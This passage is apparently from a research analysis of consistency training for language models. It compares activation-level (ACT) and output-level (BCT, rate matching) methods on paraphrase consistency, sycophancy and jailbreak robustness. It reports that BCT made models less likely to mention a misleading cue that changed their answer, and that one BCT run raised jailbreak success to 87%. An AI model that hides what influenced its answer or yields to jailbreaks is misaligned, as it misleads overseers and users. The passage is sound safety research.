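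Across the 11 datasets, the rise in similarity had almost no correlation with the rise in agreement (about 0.04, calculated from the published figures). If merging made the answers agree, the datasets with larger gains in similarity should also have larger gains in agreement. Similarity rose by far the most on WinoGrande, but agreement rose less than average there. On the third round of ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, similarity rose by 0.003 and agreement by 16 points. Eleven datasets are too few to rule out a link, and similarity in middle layers might behave differently.

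Two studies of true paraphrases also found that training on answers alone carries over to new wordings. *Hallucination-R1* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrased factual questions, then tested it on eight paraphrases per question, written by several different models. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, but the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. So among questions it answered correctly at least once, the share it answered correctly every time rose from 14% to 51%. On PopQA, a dataset it hadn't trained on, that share rose from 23% to 43%.

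Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. Choi measured inconsistency as the standard deviation of accuracy across three wordings of each test question. On general-knowledge questions, the average standard deviation fell from 0.220 to 0.162 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.158 to 0.138 in Mistral-7B and from 0.139 to 0.132 in Qwen3-4B. Llama's larger improvement may be partly an artefact, because Choi had selected questions that the same Llama model answered inconsistently, and almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on them. On maths questions, Mistral became slightly less consistent.

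None of these tests used an attacker trained against the fine-tuned model, so they were probably easier than the adaptive tests that BCT failed. The closest to an adaptive test was a set of paraphrases in *Hallucination-R1*, written by a generator trained with reinforcement learning to produce rewordings that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, answers wrongly. On these, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, though the same generator had written the training paraphrases. The three studies do show that consistency can extend to new wordings without a training loss on activations.

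### Depth in the network or position in the text?

Shah and colleagues explain ACT's advantage by citing a 2025 finding from Irpan and colleagues that BCT increases the distance between a model's internal states on clean and wrapped prompts, while ACT reduces it. Irpan and colleagues measured this in Gemma 3 4B, which was trained against sycophancy and not on long reasoning traces. Shah and colleagues don't report the distance in their own five reasoning models, so we don't know whether BCT increased it there, and the link between distance and robustness remains a hypothesis.

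Another possible explanation is where in the text each method applies its loss. ACT applies all of its loss to about six tokens just before the response, while BCT spreads its loss over a long response, most of which may have little to do with the decision to refuse. A model trained with BCT might then learn the style of a refusal without learning much about when to refuse. This would also explain the result of the replaced-reasoning test, without assuming anything about which layers changed.

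Position also explains why BCT beats ACT on failures that unfold over a whole response, where ACT has few useful tokens to match. If merged states had a general advantage, BCT wouldn't be expected to win there.

There is some evidence that the supervised part of the response matters even when no loss touches the activations. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, compared BCT with a method that rewards only the final choice. It samples 128 responses to each version of a question and measures how often they pick the option that a misleading cue favours. Each response to the version with the cue then receives the reward

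$$r = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{clean}})(T - p_{\text{cue}})$$

Here the two p's are the rates of picking the favoured option with and without the cue, and T is 1 if this response picked that option and 0 otherwise. With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that picks the favoured option scores −0.21 and one that doesn't scores +0.14. Nothing else in the response affects its score.

The models were trained on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested on five others. In Llama-3.1-8B, rate matching and BCT reduced cue-following on the new cues by about the same amount. In GPT-OSS-20B, rate matching reduced it but BCT didn't, mainly because BCT made the model more likely to stick with a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. When a cue had changed a model's answer, BCT also made both models less likely to mention the cue, while rate matching mostly preserved how often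 they mentioned it.

So two output-level methods generalised differently in the same model. They differ in training method as well as in the text they supervise, since one uses reinforcement learning and the other imitates saved responses. But merging can't be the only thing that decides transfer unless rate matching causes merging, and nobody has checked whether it does.

Transfer also depends on whether the trained behaviour suits the new situation. Gautam and colleagues found that training Gemma 3 27B with BCT to stay calm under repeated rejection raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%, presumably because the model had learned to keep engaging. Training against sycophancy with MLPCT, an activation-level method, made prefill attacks less effective but increased the distress the model expressed under repeated rejection.

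The comparison between ACT and BCT is also uneven because Shah and colleagues didn't train the two equally hard. They tuned ACT's LoRA settings for each model, looking for the largest change that kept its output stable, and trained for up to 70 passes over the data. For BCT, they used the same recipe for all models and mostly trained for four to six passes. In the jailbreak runs, ACT lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points and BCT by 0.4 to 2.4. Some of ACT's robustness may come from the stronger intervention, not from anything specific to ACT.

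The ACT loss always covered every layer, so no run in the study varied depth while keeping position fixed. The nearest evidence is the earlier run on Gemma 2 2B, in which ACT kept most of its benefit against sycophancy when only the second half of the layers could change. That run didn't test ACT against an attacker.

Position therefore explains the results at least as well as depth does, but it makes a different prediction for short answers to paraphrased questions. The model produces a single yes or no from the last token of the prompt, which is one of the tokens ACT trains. BCT and ACT would then act at the same place in the text, so an advantage due to position should mostly disappear, while one due to merging should remain.
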